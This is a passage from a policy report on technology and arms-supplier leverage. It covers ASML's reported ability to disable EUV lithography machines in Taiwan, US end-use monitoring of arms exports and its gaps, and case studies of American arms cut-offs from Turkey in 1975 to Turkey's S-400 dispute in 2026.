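The reported shut-off covers only EUV machines, but chip factories also use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) note in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that the Chinese company SMIC has used DUV machines to make seven-nanometre chips, a generation or more behind the best, by printing several patterns on the same wafer. This method is expensive and produces more defective chips. Still, if every EUV machine were disabled, an invader might be able to use the factory's DUV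 machines in the same way for as long as they kept working.

### Why an EUV machine needs so much service

An EUV machine makes its light by firing about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber, according to Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates*. A laser hits each droplet twice, first flattening it into a disc and then heating it to roughly 220,000°C. This turns the tin into a plasma that emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine must keep its whole optical path in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

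Tin gradually builds up on the collector, the large mirror that gathers light from the plasma, so the collector needs replacing about once a year. The other mirrors come from the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, which makes them to tolerances of fractions of a nanometre. A customer could not get substitutes elsewhere.

Even a machine in working order can make bad chips. Gilli and colleagues describe thousands of interdependent processes that must stay within tolerances often smaller than an atom. Small errors in alignment, temperature, vibration or timing reduce the share of chips that work. Someone has to keep finding and correcting these errors, and much of the skill comes from years of trial and error with these particular machines. Gilli and colleagues argue that getting the machine does not give a country that skill.

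Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* reports that, according to ASML, EUV machines need ongoing maintenance by ASML employees. TSMC is more self-reliant than most customers could be because, under a joint service contract, its engineers do some routine maintenance and have access to the machines' systems. Even so, Bloomberg's sources said that the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts.

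### How long would a machine run unaided?

There is no published record of an EUV machine running without ASML's support, and if Fouquet is right that every machine is monitored or returned, it may never have happened. Chinese factories under service bans don't help much in estimating how long a machine would run without support, because they have no EUV machines. Any estimate has to start from the life of the machine's collector, which is about a year according to a secondary source.

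If a factory staggered its collector replacements evenly through the year, the average collector would have about six months left on the day support ended. Roughly one machine in twelve would need a new collector each month, and after a year every collector would be past its normal life. A dirty collector reflects less light, so the machine prints more slowly but does not stop at once. If engineers on site could swap and align collectors, the factory could keep printing for longer by using spares, or by running only half its machines and saving the other half's collectors.

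But the collector is only one of more than 100,000 components, and others may well fail sooner. If "quickly" in Bloomberg's report means days or weeks, the collector's life is close to the longest a captor could hope to keep a machine running. A reasonable guess is that output would fall noticeably within weeks, most machines would no longer make good chips after six months, and few would last much beyond a year. This assumes that some of TSMC's engineers keep working. Without them, production might end within days.

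| | Remote command | Withdrawal of parts and engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Almost at once, if the machine is connected | Probably weeks to a year |
| What it requires | A working connection and someone authorised to give the order | Control over exports of parts, and staff who leave or refuse to work |
| What a captor could try | Unplug the machines first, or replace the software | Use up stocks, strip some machines for parts, or pressure staff to stay |
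| Public evidence | Anonymous accounts of a private assurance | ASML's public statements and the known wear on parts |

Evertiq argued that ASML might not need a remote command, because its technicians would be unlikely to stay through an invasion and the machines would stop without them. This may underestimate how many would stay, since many would have homes and families in Taiwan, leaving an island under attack is difficult, and an occupier could offer money or use force. The supply of parts is a more dependable control, because the hardest ones to make come from Europe and an occupier could not force anyone in Taiwan to produce them.

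Neither method would stop a captor from taking the machines apart to study them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, partly by copying components from older ASML equipment. According to Silicon Canals, the prototype generates EUV light but has not produced working chips, and its hardest problem is the mirrors. A disabled machine in Taiwan would still contain a full set of mirrors. Gilli and colleagues think this access could speed up work on components and subsystems, but would not supply the experience, suppliers and maintenance needed to make and run such machines competitively.

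### Denying an invader the factories

A shut-off would be meant to make the factories useless to China if it took Taiwan. Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the Bangkok Post's copy of the Bloomberg report, so whoever controlled working factories there would gain a great deal.

Before the Bloomberg report appeared, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factory inoperable. Bloomberg treated this as a hint that the machines could be disabled remotely. But Liu's statement fits ordinary supplier dependence at least as well, because a factory cut off from foreign parts would also stop, even if nobody sent a command.

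McKinney and Harris proposed a more drastic plan in the US Army War College's journal in November 2021. They argued that China could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened, and that an American threat to fight a great-power war was losing credibility. They instead proposed deterrence by punishment, which means convincing China that it would suffer unacceptable harm even if it conquered the island. The best-known part of the plan, as Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwan should adopt a broken nest policy and destroy TSMC* summarises it, was for Taiwan to destroy its own chip industry as soon as an invasion began. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, so the loss would have hurt its economy badly. McKinney and Harris also wanted Washington to make the status quo more tolerable for Beijing, so that China would lose less by not invading.

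The obvious objection is that China might invade anyway. In December 2021 the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office posted an article on its website saying that reunification was "definitely not for TSMC". This proves little, because Beijing would want to dismiss the threat whether or not it worked. But McKinney and Harris themselves attribute the danger of an invasion to a military balance that has moved in China's favour and to Taiwan's drift away from the mainland, neither of which has much to do with chips. A government that believed it was about to lose Taiwan for good might accept the loss of the factories. Destroying them would then make an invasion more damaging to China but wouldn't remove the reason for it.

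The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC during a war would weaken Taiwan's forces, who need advanced chips for their missiles. The article favors an embargo on chip sales to China, which would spare the factories but would not cover chips made in factories China had already captured. The embargo would work better if ASML could also stop the machines in those factories.

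A threat to shut the machines off remotely is more credible than a threat to demolish them because it would do Taiwan less damage. If ASML can reverse the shut-off, Taiwan could recover its chip industry after repelling an attack. But a reversible shut-off is also a weaker punishment, because China might expect to negotiate a restart once it held the island, and it would have help from every company that needed TSMC's chips. A permanent shut-off would remove that prospect, but Taiwan and its customers would bear much of the loss.

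In either form, the threat is meant to deter whoever might seize the machines, not to pressure TSMC, which bought them. Nobody is reported to have asked TSMC to change its conduct, and Bloomberg described it as one of the two companies able to disable the machines. The implied demand is addressed to China, which has never been allowed to buy an EUV machine. Even a proven shut-off would therefore not show that a supplier can use a customer's dependence to change what that customer does. Peace in the Taiwan Strait cannot prove that the threat works, either.

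TSMC still has to trust ASML, because a command that could disable the machines after an occupier seized them could also disable them while TSMC was running them. Doctorow saw the same risk in the locked harvesters. For now, the interests of ASML, TSMC and their governments largely coincide, and a threat to disable TSMC's machines would endanger ASML's sales to its largest EUV customer.

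## What does end-use monitoring of arms sales detect, and what follows?

Few exported weapons transmit data to their maker as ASML's EUV machines do, so the United States sends officials to inspect them. In end-use monitoring, the exporting state checks that buyers hold, use and pass on what they bought only as agreed. The officials find weapons that are missing, badly stored or in the wrong hands, but they are much less likely to learn that a buyer has misused a weapon it still holds. Few breaches are known to have had consequences for the buyer.

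### The legal duty and the buyer's promises

Congress created the duty to monitor in 1996. The law, 22 USC 2785 (*End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services*), requires the president to run a programme that gives "reasonable assurance" that recipients are following American rules on use, transfer and security, and are using the items for the purposes for which they were provided. The programme must concentrate on sensitive technology, items that are easy to divert and items whose misuse would have serious consequences. All of this applies only "to the extent practicable", so the law does not require officials to check everything.

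The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) manages arms transfers for the Pentagon. *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of its manual, sets out the buyer's obligations. A government that buys weapons from the US government promises to use them only for their intended purpose and not to transfer them to anyone else without written American consent. It also promises to protect them about as well as the United States would and to let American officials observe how it uses them.

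The buyer's promise about how it will use the weapons is the vaguest. If an agreement does not define the permitted uses, the list in the law applies, which includes internal security and legitimate self-defence. Two governments can disagree much more easily about whether an air strike was legitimate self-defence than about whether a serial number is missing.

### Golden Sentry

DSCA's monitoring programme, Golden Sentry, covers weapons that the American government itself sells or gives to other governments. Military teams at American embassies do most of the checking.

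Routine checks apply to nearly all the arms sold, and they depend on what an official happens to see. An embassy team has to make at least one check each quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. On one visit that GAO auditors joined for *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), officials saw American helicopters under maintenance and afterwards filled in a form. On another occasion, an official noticed markings on some vehicles that suggested the buyer had passed them to an unauthorised unit.

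Under the stricter enhanced checks, the team inspects the buyer's storage sites once a year and counts the items by serial number. Missile containers have seals, and one official told GAO that if he found a broken seal, he would examine the missile for tampering. For some sales, the United States also requires measures such as electronic monitoring or keeping the item in American custody, and the buyer pays the extra cost.

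The list of items that get enhanced checks is not public. In May 2026, DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) tightened the procedure for adding items to it. A general, admiral or senior civilian must now sign each recommendation. The criteria are whether losing the item would reveal critical American technology, compromise built-in encryption, or give terrorists or saboteurs a weapon they could easily carry and hide.

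### From delivery to a suspected breach

Suppose an army buys 500 night-vision devices that are subject to enhanced checks. Before the devices ship, the American service handling the sale sends their serial numbers to DSCA, and the numbers go into a database. The embassy team and the army agree on a control plan for how the army will store, protect, use and account for the devices. Each year after that, the team visits the storerooms and checks the devices against the database.

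If ten are missing, the team must immediately tell DSCA, the State Department and the American regional military command. DSCA gives the incident a tracking number and judges whether the report is credible. Its director can also order a special inspection, with a list of items to find and a deadline. The State Department then investigates, decides whether the buyer broke its agreement and how to respond, and informs Congress if the law requires it.

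The first half of this procedure sometimes works. One embassy team told GAO that an official had discovered the loss of some night-vision devices during an inventory. But a Pentagon official said that teams might not tell the State Department about badly secured devices, because a report could disrupt relations with the buyer. Officials in four countries said that if they found a problem such as the wrong lock on a storage door, they might first ask the buyer to fix it. That is sensible for a lock, but it means the official count of incidents is too low.

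### Inspectors need the buyer's help

DSCA also sends its own teams to assess how well embassies and buyers follow the rules. It publishes a two-year plan of these visits, and the embassy tells the buyer when one is coming. About 15 days before the visit, the embassy confirms with the buyer which sites the team will enter and which items it will see. This gives the buyer time to replace a lock or bring back equipment it has lent to the wrong unit. A loss is harder to hide, because the buyer cannot easily replace a device with a particular serial number.

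According to the manual, if a buyer does not give the team proper entry credentials, the result will be an unfavourable report. Several embassy teams told GAO that buyers' restrictions or active fighting had kept them away from sites where they were supposed to make enhanced checks.

War causes the largest gaps in monitoring. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) examined the first year of the war that followed Hamas's attack in October 2023. Noury (2025) reported that in November 2024 the Pentagon had records for 44% of the items in Israel that required enhanced monitoring, down from 69% before the war. Officials could not track 42 deliveries, containing more than four million munitions, because Israel had already sent much of the equipment into action. The Jerusalem Post reported that travel restrictions and staff shortages had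 prevented many inspections, and that the auditors did not treat incomplete monitoring as evidence of misuse. The figures do not establish how Israel used the weapons.

Since 2022, DSCA's rules have allowed buyers in places too dangerous for inspectors, such as war zones, to submit their own inventories, sometimes made with approved barcode scanners. Buyers themselves disclosed 15 of the incidents that DSCA was tracking in early 2025. But embassy officials told GAO that some governments are more willing or able to self-report than others, and a government that had sold its missiles would be unlikely to report it.

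### Possession and use

Even with full access, inspectors would learn more about where weapons are than about how buyers use them. GAO concluded in 2022 that the Pentagon's checks were not designed to detect use for unauthorised purposes. An official in a storeroom can see that 20 missiles are gone, and the embassy has to verify that the buyer reports the missiles it fires, but neither step establishes whether the target was permitted. Audits and location checks for AI chips would have the same problem establishing how the chips were used.

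Evidence of misuse has to come from elsewhere, such as intelligence, witnesses or the press. DSCA or the State Department learned of 12 of the tracked incidents from news or social media. In 2023 the State Department set up a separate procedure for reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons. It considers possible breaches of the sale agreement, but it starts with a report of harm rather than an inspection.

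An allegation about use is also harder to prove. In one case DSCA reported that a buyer might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided this was not a violation, because the sale agreement had not clearly limited how the buyer could use the aircraft. It told the embassy to clarify the requirements.

### Blue Lantern

American companies also sell weapons directly to foreign customers, under export licences from the State Department. The department monitors these sales through a programme called Blue Lantern. It can check a sale before it grants the licence, after that but before the goods leave, or after they arrive. It uses the early checks to find out whether the buyer is genuine and the deal legitimate, and the later ones to find out whether the goods arrived and the recipient is keeping to the conditions.

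Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an American trade law firm, summarised the department's fiscal year 2025 results and gave many of the previous year's figures for comparison. The 2024 share of unfavourable cases comes from an earlier summary by the firm.

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks begun | 292 | More than 390 |
| Countries in which checks began | 70 | 82 |
| Cases closed | 341 | More than 350 |
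| Share of closed cases found unfavourable | More than one-third | 27% |
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information or an unreliable party | 27 | 29 |
| Order or receipt of goods not confirmed | 10 | 20 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

The share of problems among all exports is probably lower than 27%, because officials look hardest at deals that seem risky. They choose what to check partly by comparing the names on licence applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entities. An unfavourable result also does not prove that the buyer broke the rules. In 2025 more than half of these results were refusals to cooperate, and a company may refuse because it has something to hide or because it resents the questions. When officials find the problem before shipment, the buyer has received nothing it could misuse.

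For the same reasons, the fall since 2024 does not show that buyers are behaving better. Officials may have picked less suspicious deals to check. The share has moved in both directions before. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that more than 40% of closed cases had problems in 2019 and that less than a third did in 2022. Regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50% in 2025, but the region accounted for only 4% of new checks, or about 16.

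Blue Lantern has one advantage over Golden Sentry because it can run checks before shipment, while Golden Sentry inspects after delivery. If a pre-shipment check has an unfavourable result, the State Department can refuse the licence while the goods are still in the United States. It can also remove a suspect company from the deal or add it to the watch list.

### The F-35 parts that went to Hong Kong

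Some losses happen in transit. In September 2026 a shipment of F-35 parts left Australia for repair in the United States but ended up in Hong Kong (Chirls, 2026, *Federal probe into diversion of F-35 parts to Hong Kong*). Politico first reported the story on 18 September (Gray, 2026, *F-35 Spare Parts Diverted to Hong Kong, Prompting U.S. and Australian Investigations*). The shipment included a weapons-bay door and a cockpit canopy designed to deflect radar.

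The F-35 Joint Program Office acknowledged "a shipment issue" and said it was trying to get the parts back. *Has China received US F-35 parts by diverting an Australian shipment?* (2026) reports that Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the parts were not "sensitive" and that China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the incident. On 23 September Bloomberg reported, citing people briefed on the matter, that the Chinese government had taken possession of the parts. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Sensitive-looking stealth components diverted to Hong Kong during U.S.-bound shipment* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's account, which described the parts as potentially sensitive. On 24 September the United States was still trying to retrieve them, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probing how shipment of F-35 fighter jet parts was diverted* (2026).

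It is unclear from that week's reports who sent the shipment to Hong Kong, or whether it was a mistake. Neither the American nor the Australian authorities had suggested that Beijing diverted it deliberately. Marles had an obvious reason to play down the loss, and given the canopy's design, it is hard to believe that the parts would be of no interest to an engineer studying stealth.

An annual count in an Australian storeroom would not have prevented this. DSCA's manual lists shipping among the stages at which weapons are most vulnerable to diversion. The buyer may not have broken any promise, since uninstalled F-35 parts belong to the American government. The case does show that a buyer's dependence also creates a risk for the supplier, because each part the buyer has to send abroad for repair can go missing on the way.

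### What happens after a report

GAO's 2025 review is the best public evidence of what the State Department does with suspected breaches. The review ran from June 2024 to August 2025 and covered only government-to-government transfers. GAO analysed DSCA's list of 158 incidents, most of them reported between 2019 and 2024, and asked detailed questions about 12 cases. It also interviewed officials at ten diplomatic posts and visited five countries. GAO chose the 12 cases for variety, so they cannot be used to estimate rates for all incidents. It also found three incidents that were missing from DSCA's list.

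DSCA's list showed 105 cases as closed and 53 as open. It recorded no State Department finding for 43 of the closed cases and no clear finding for another 30. An official planning the next sale could therefore look up the result of only 32 closed cases, fewer than a third. The State Department had received 23 of the open cases more than three years earlier.

The department did not have better records of its own. For ten of the 12 selected cases it could not produce any documents about its findings or actions, and officials said they had to search old emails for information. Some of these incidents were serious:

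- In April 2022 the department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The list gave the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the responsible official said he had never investigated it.
- A report from February 2020 alleged that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. Five years later the case was still open, and the official in charge did not remember it.
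- In November 2023 a buyer may have tampered with an American weapon. The investigation was unfinished in February 2025, while the government was considering giving the same buyer similar weapons.

From January 2019 to February 2025, the department reported only three violations to Congress. Two occurred in the same country, where a hostile armed group was operating American vehicles. In the third, a buyer had not properly secured its equipment. This appears to be a case GAO describes elsewhere, in which a government moved American fighter jets to bases the United States had not approved.

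The law requires a prompt report to Congress when a substantial violation "may have occurred", but officials said they usually waited until they had confirmed one. They also could not confirm that they had told Congress about five other apparently unauthorised transfers. GAO criticised the department for being unable to show that it had considered whether to report the remaining incidents, but did not conclude that all of them should have been reported.

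### Will the seller punish a customer?

By law, a buyer that commits a substantial violation loses its right to further sales and deliveries until the president determines that the violation has stopped and receives assurances that it will not happen again. But the president can let cash sales and existing orders continue by certifying that stopping them would seriously harm American security, unless Congress passes a resolution against the buyer. The State Department classed all three violations it reported as not substantial, so none triggered the ban.

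In one documented case, after confirming an unauthorised transfer, it did penalise the country by pausing security assistance and redirecting millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. GAO does not name the country or say whether its conduct changed. Whether such cut-offs work as punishment is a separate question from whether officials detect the breach.

Sales usually continue while an investigation is open. American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 governments in GAO's selected cases while those incidents were under investigation. This is weaker evidence of leniency than the total suggests, because some of the allegations were unproven or so minor that few people would cancel a fighter sale over them. Still, a buyer could reasonably infer that an open investigation will not prevent its next purchase.

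In about 2019, the office that oversees the government's arms sales took over investigating these breaches from an office that specialised in compliance. Its role in sales gives it a conflict of interest, although GAO's evidence points at least as strongly to neglect. Officials said they had too many other duties, had no procedure to follow and kept no proper records. Either problem gives buyers little reason to fear the consequences of a breach.

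The State Department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations. In its reply of 3 September 2025, printed in GAO's full report, it agreed to tell embassies what to report, set time limits for investigations, record the findings and share them with DSCA. It also agreed to write procedures for deciding what to tell Congress, and said several of these changes would require more resources.

The Pentagon has been less willing to accept criticism. In 2022 it rejected GAO's advice that DSCA needed policies for recording incidents, and it later said its existing guidance already covered this. GAO disagreed, and in 2025 it found that DSCA's regional managers were still recording incidents in different ways. After the audit in Israel, the U.S. command for the Middle East agreed to an inspection of the embassy's monitoring office in fiscal year 2026. Pentagon officials said in September 2024 that they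 were working with the State Department on a study of whether Golden Sentry can detect misuse.

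## Have cut-offs of arms support changed what governments did?

Cut-offs of arms support have sometimes changed what governments did, but rarely on matters the buyer considered vital. Of six prominent American cut-offs that began between 1975 and 2019, only the one against Israel clearly got most of what Washington wanted. Indonesia made one urgent concession, probably more because of money than weapons. Turkey kept its troops in Cyprus, Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, and Iran held American hostages for 444 days. Turkey also accepted the Russian missiles that led Washington to deny it the F-35, although as of December 2026 it may be about to give up the missiles.

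| Case | Demand | Withheld | Military effect | Change of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 1975 to 1978 | Progress on Cyprus | Arms, aid and parts | About half of military aircraft out of use | No settlement; Turkey restricted American bases |
| Iran, from 1979 | Release of the hostages | Parts for 79 F-14s and other weapons | Fewer jets could fly, but some fought throughout the war with Iraq | Release after 14 months, in a deal mainly about money |
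| Pakistan, from 1990 | No nuclear device | Aid and 71 F-16s on order | Air force kept its first F-16s but could not expand the fleet | Possibly a temporary freeze; nuclear tests in 1998 |
| Indonesia, from 1999 | Peacekeepers in East Timor; later, trials of those responsible for the violence | Arms, training and parts | None at first; many aircraft short of parts later | Accepted peacekeepers within days; no lasting convictions |
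| Israel, 2004 to 2005 | No upgrade of China's Harpy drones; stricter export controls | Part in F-35 development and some technology | Little | Largely complied |
| Turkey, from 2019 | No Russian S-400 missiles | Up to 100 F-35s and work making parts | Gap in its plans for new fighters | Took the missiles; reportedly agreed in 2026 to give them up |

### Turkey and Cyprus

Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974, after a coup there backed by Greece's military rulers, and soon held more than a third of the island. Congress cut off military aid and sales to Turkey in February 1975 and would not let them resume without substantial progress towards an agreement on military forces in Cyprus. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XXI*, Congress was also protesting against what it saw as the Ford administration's tilt towards Turkey.

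Few buyers have depended on one supplier as heavily as Turkey did on the United States. In the month the embargo began, American intelligence agencies estimated in the State Department's memorandum *Turkey After the US Arms Cutoff* that the United States had provided over 90% of Turkey's military equipment, including about 85% of its aircraft. They noted that only 16 of the 40 F-4E fighter-bombers Turkey had bought had arrived, and predicted that its air force would be in serious trouble in about three months. Some senior Turkish officers believed their forces would run short of parts after seven to ten days of fighting with Greece.

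Even so, the memorandum said there was "no chance" that Turkey would soon soften its position on Cyprus, and predicted that Turkey would retaliate in stages against American bases. But it said the strain on supplies might eventually give Turkey a reason to withdraw a significant part of its force, especially if Turkey thought this would restart deliveries.

Both forecasts were largely right. *The U.S. Arms Embargo of 1975–1978* (Durmaz, 2014) reports that half of Turkey's military aircraft were soon out of use for lack of parts. The figure comes from a Turkish business organisation rather than air force records, so it is only a rough guide. Turkey halted activity at most of the 26 bases with American staff, according to *Turkey and US Security Between NATO and the Islamic World* (2023), and its military command stopped sending NATO routine readiness reports.

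Turkey also found other suppliers. Italy sold it F-104S fighters, apparently paid for with Libyan money. Italy built the F-104 under licence from an American design, and GAO later reviewed whether the transfers were legal. West Germany resumed a $100 million aid programme. Durmaz writes that Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, encouraged the West German help because he wanted to keep Turkey's forces working for NATO. The executive branch was therefore helping Turkey withstand a cut-off that Congress had ordered.

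Congress eased the embargo in October 1975. In March 1976 the United States and Turkey signed a new defence agreement covering American installations in Turkey, as a U.S. Senate hearing record shows. President Carter then asked Congress to end the embargo. The Senate agreed in July 1978, and the White House's *Arms Embargo Against Turkey* (1978) welcomed the vote as good for NATO and for the people of Greece, Turkey and Cyprus. The embargo ended later that year without a settlement in Cyprus, and Turkish troops are still in the north of the island.

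The embargo therefore weakened Turkey's forces without achieving its political aim. It also gave Turkey a reason to make its own weapons. Durmaz credits the embargo with starting the growth of a defence industry whose exports reached $1.4 billion in 2013. Other policies contributed, including rules that made foreign sellers produce part of each weapon in Turkey, but Turkey adopted those rules partly because of the embargo.

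### Iran's F-14s

The Shah of Iran ordered 80 F-14 fighters from the United States, and 79 had arrived by the time a revolution overthrew him in February 1979. That November, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. President Carter demanded the hostages' release and stopped shipments of military parts within days. The loss mattered much more after Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. During the American election campaign that autumn, Carter said he would deliver equipment Iran had already paid for if the hostages came home.

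Iran released the American hostages on 20 January 1981, but its shortage of weapons parts was probably a minor reason. In September 1980, Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had set four conditions concerning the Shah's wealth, Iran's frozen assets, American legal claims and a promise not to interfere in Iran. The final agreement released nearly $8 billion of Iranian money, and Washington did not resume arms deliveries. Iran also had less reason to keep the hostages, since the clerics had already used the crisis to strengthen their position at home and a new American president was about to take office.

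Iran's F-14s lasted longer than many Western experts had expected. Iranian crews stripped some jets to keep others flying, while the government bought parts through middlemen and learned to make some itself. Estimates of how many could fly at once during the war with Iraq range from fewer than 20 to several dozen. Some were still in service decades later, and in 2007 the Pentagon was shredding its own retired F-14s to keep Iran from getting the parts. An F-35 owner could not count on doing as well, because the F-35 needs far more continuing data and software from its maker.

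The United States later tried offering Iran weapons instead of withholding them. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly supplied about 2,000 anti-tank missiles and parts for Hawk air-defence missiles, hoping Iran would help free Americans held in Lebanon. Three hostages came home, but kidnappers took three more. Iran's need for weapons gave the United States leverage, but Iran had at least as much through its influence over the kidnappers.

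### Pakistan and the Pressler Amendment

The Pressler Amendment, which Congress passed in 1985, allowed American aid and government arms sales to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush gave this certification while Pakistan was helping them arm Afghan fighters against the Soviet Union. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, and in October 1990 Bush refused to certify.

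Pakistan had received 40 F-16s in the 1980s and ordered 71 more. The manufacturer built 28 of these, but the United States kept them in storage in Arizona even though Pakistan had paid about $658 million towards the order. The cut-off was less complete for the aircraft Pakistan already had, because the Bush administration decided that the law still allowed commercial sales of spare parts and continued to license some.

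Pakistan may have made a partial concession. Its foreign secretary said publicly in 1992 that the country could assemble a nuclear device but had frozen further production. If the freeze was real, the hope of restoring aid is a plausible reason for it. But Pakistan kept what it had already made. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, President Clinton offered to seek the release of the F-16s if Pakistan did not test its own. Pakistan carried out its tests about two weeks after India's.

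Pakistan could turn to China, though Chinese weapons were not an equal replacement. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) reports that Pakistan's imports from China rose notably during suspensions of American arms support, but that during the Cold War they were mostly small arms and less advanced equipment. It also finds that Pakistan made some narrow concessions to keep its F-16s supplied. Pakistan's fear of India limited these concessions. *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, And Incentives For Counterterrorism Cooperation* similarly argues that American aid meant to secure help against terrorists can backfire when the recipient has more pressing strategic priorities.

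In 2005 the United States agreed to sell Pakistan F-16s again. Pakistan still had its nuclear weapons, but the United States once more needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

### Indonesia and East Timor

On 30 August 1999 the people of East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975, voted for independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed many civilians and drove much of the population from their homes. Foreign governments demanded that Indonesia stop the violence or let in an international force. On 9 September US President Bill Clinton suspended military ties with Indonesia, and over the next two days he stopped arms sales. Britain halted deliveries of Hawk jets. On 12 September Indonesia's president, B. J. Habibie, agreed to accept peacekeepers, and the first landed eight days later.

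Three days is too short for an army to run out of parts, so although the timing fits a successful cut-off, Indonesia's generals could at most have taken the arms measures as a warning of losses to come and a sign of how isolated they were. They had C-130 transport aircraft, about a dozen American F-16s and a valued relationship with the American armed forces at stake.

The financial threat was larger and more immediate. Indonesia's economy had shrunk by about 13% in 1998, and the government relied on loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. In the same week, the IMF postponed a mission required for further lending, the World Bank's president wrote to Habibie about the violence, and Clinton warned that the crisis would wreck Indonesia's recovery. Financial pressure therefore probably mattered more than the arms cut-off, but the two came too close together to measure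 separately. Habibie had also offered East Timor the vote himself, so he was less attached to the territory than his generals were.

The next few years are a better test of the arms measures, because the lending resumed while many of the military restrictions stayed. Congress now wanted Indonesia to punish those responsible for the violence. The restrictions did more damage over time, and when a tsunami struck Sumatra in December 2004, much of Indonesia's C-130 fleet could not fly for lack of parts. But the courts in Jakarta eventually acquitted everyone they had tried over East Timor, and in 2003 Indonesia bought four Russian Sukhoi fighters. Washington restored full military ties in November 2005, when it wanted Indonesia's help against terrorism.

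### Israel and the Harpy drones

Israel sold China Harpy drones, which find and attack radars, in the 1990s. In 2004 China sent some of them or their parts back to Israel for work. The Pentagon believed the work was an upgrade that would make the drones more dangerous to American and Taiwanese forces. Israel called it maintenance and said the Harpy contained no American technology. If so, Washington could not base an objection on a buyer's promise about reselling American equipment.

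The United States had other ways to apply pressure. It suspended Israel's part in developing the F-35 and reportedly withheld night-vision equipment and other technology. Israel's existing aircraft could still fly, so the immediate military effect was slight. But Israel was receiving more than $2 billion a year in American military aid, and it wanted the F-35 so that it could keep its lead over neighbouring air forces.

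In August 2005 the US and Israeli defence ministries announced an understanding on technology exports. Israel reportedly returned the drones to China without upgrading them, gave Washington more say over sensitive sales and passed a stricter export-control law in 2007. The two countries then resumed cooperation on the F-35.

This is the clearest success of the six. Washington made a specific demand and withheld things Israel wanted, and Israel moved toward meeting it. Israel had no other obvious reason to disappoint China, a promising customer. Washington had also won a similar dispute in 2000, when Israel cancelled the sale of a Phalcon radar aircraft to China, so Israel knew that the United States was serious and that relations could recover after it complied.

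### Turkey, the F-35 and the S-400

The United States warned Turkey that it could not have both the F-35 and the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that the S-400's radars would gather data on how to detect the jet. Turkey received the first parts of the system in July 2019, and the United States removed it from the F-35 programme within days.

Turkey lost its planned F-35 fleet before it had one in service. Newdick (2026), in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*, reports that Turkey had planned to buy as many as 100 F-35As. Turkish companies made more than 900 components and did an estimated 6% to 7% of the programme's industrial work. The Pentagon had to find other suppliers for these parts, and it had largely phased out the Turkish contracts by 2022.

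Turkey has had trouble filling the gap. In 2024 the United States approved the possible sale of 40 new F-16s and upgrade kits for 79 older ones, but the deal has moved slowly. Turkey tried to buy as many as 40 Eurofighter Typhoons and signed for 20. It is also developing its own stealth fighter, the TF Kaan, but has problems with the engine supply.

For years the cut-off did not persuade Turkey to give up its S-400 missiles, but the threat of another may have deterred it from using them. The Stimson Center reported in 2023 that Turkey had refrained from activating the system for fear of further sanctions and of losing the chance to buy Western aircraft.

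On 1 December 2026 President Trump said Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" its S-400s and that the United States would supply F-35s. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had met his Turkish counterpart, Yaşar Güler, the day before. At the meeting Güler asked for the original 100 jets on the original terms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*. Hegseth said Washington would have to verify that the missiles were gone before a sale could move forward.

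The exchange is far from complete. The State Department told Newdick that its position had not changed and that American law bars Turkey from acquiring F-35s while it has the S-400. By 3 December nobody had announced a recipient for the missiles, and Greece's defence minister said his Saudi counterpart had ruled out taking them. A day later, *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* (Satam, 2026) described Turkey's return only as a possibility.

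If Turkey hands over the missiles, its expulsion will be part of the reason, because the demand has not changed since 2019 and Turkey still wants the F-35. But Turkey will have taken more than seven years to comply, and it will be giving up a system it reportedly hardly used. The prospect of receiving the jets may matter more to Turkey now than the punishment did in 2019.

### What the statistical studies found

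Six prominent cases cannot establish how often arms pressure works. Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, looked for wider patterns in 191 American attempts to use arms to influence recipients between 1950 and 1992. He tested 16 conditions that might affect success, using a logit model, a standard method for outcomes that are either yes or no. In general form, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

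Here p is the probability of success and each x is a condition, such as the share of the recipient's weapons that comes from the United States. If the coefficient b for that condition is positive, a larger American share is associated with higher odds of success, holding the other conditions in the model constant.

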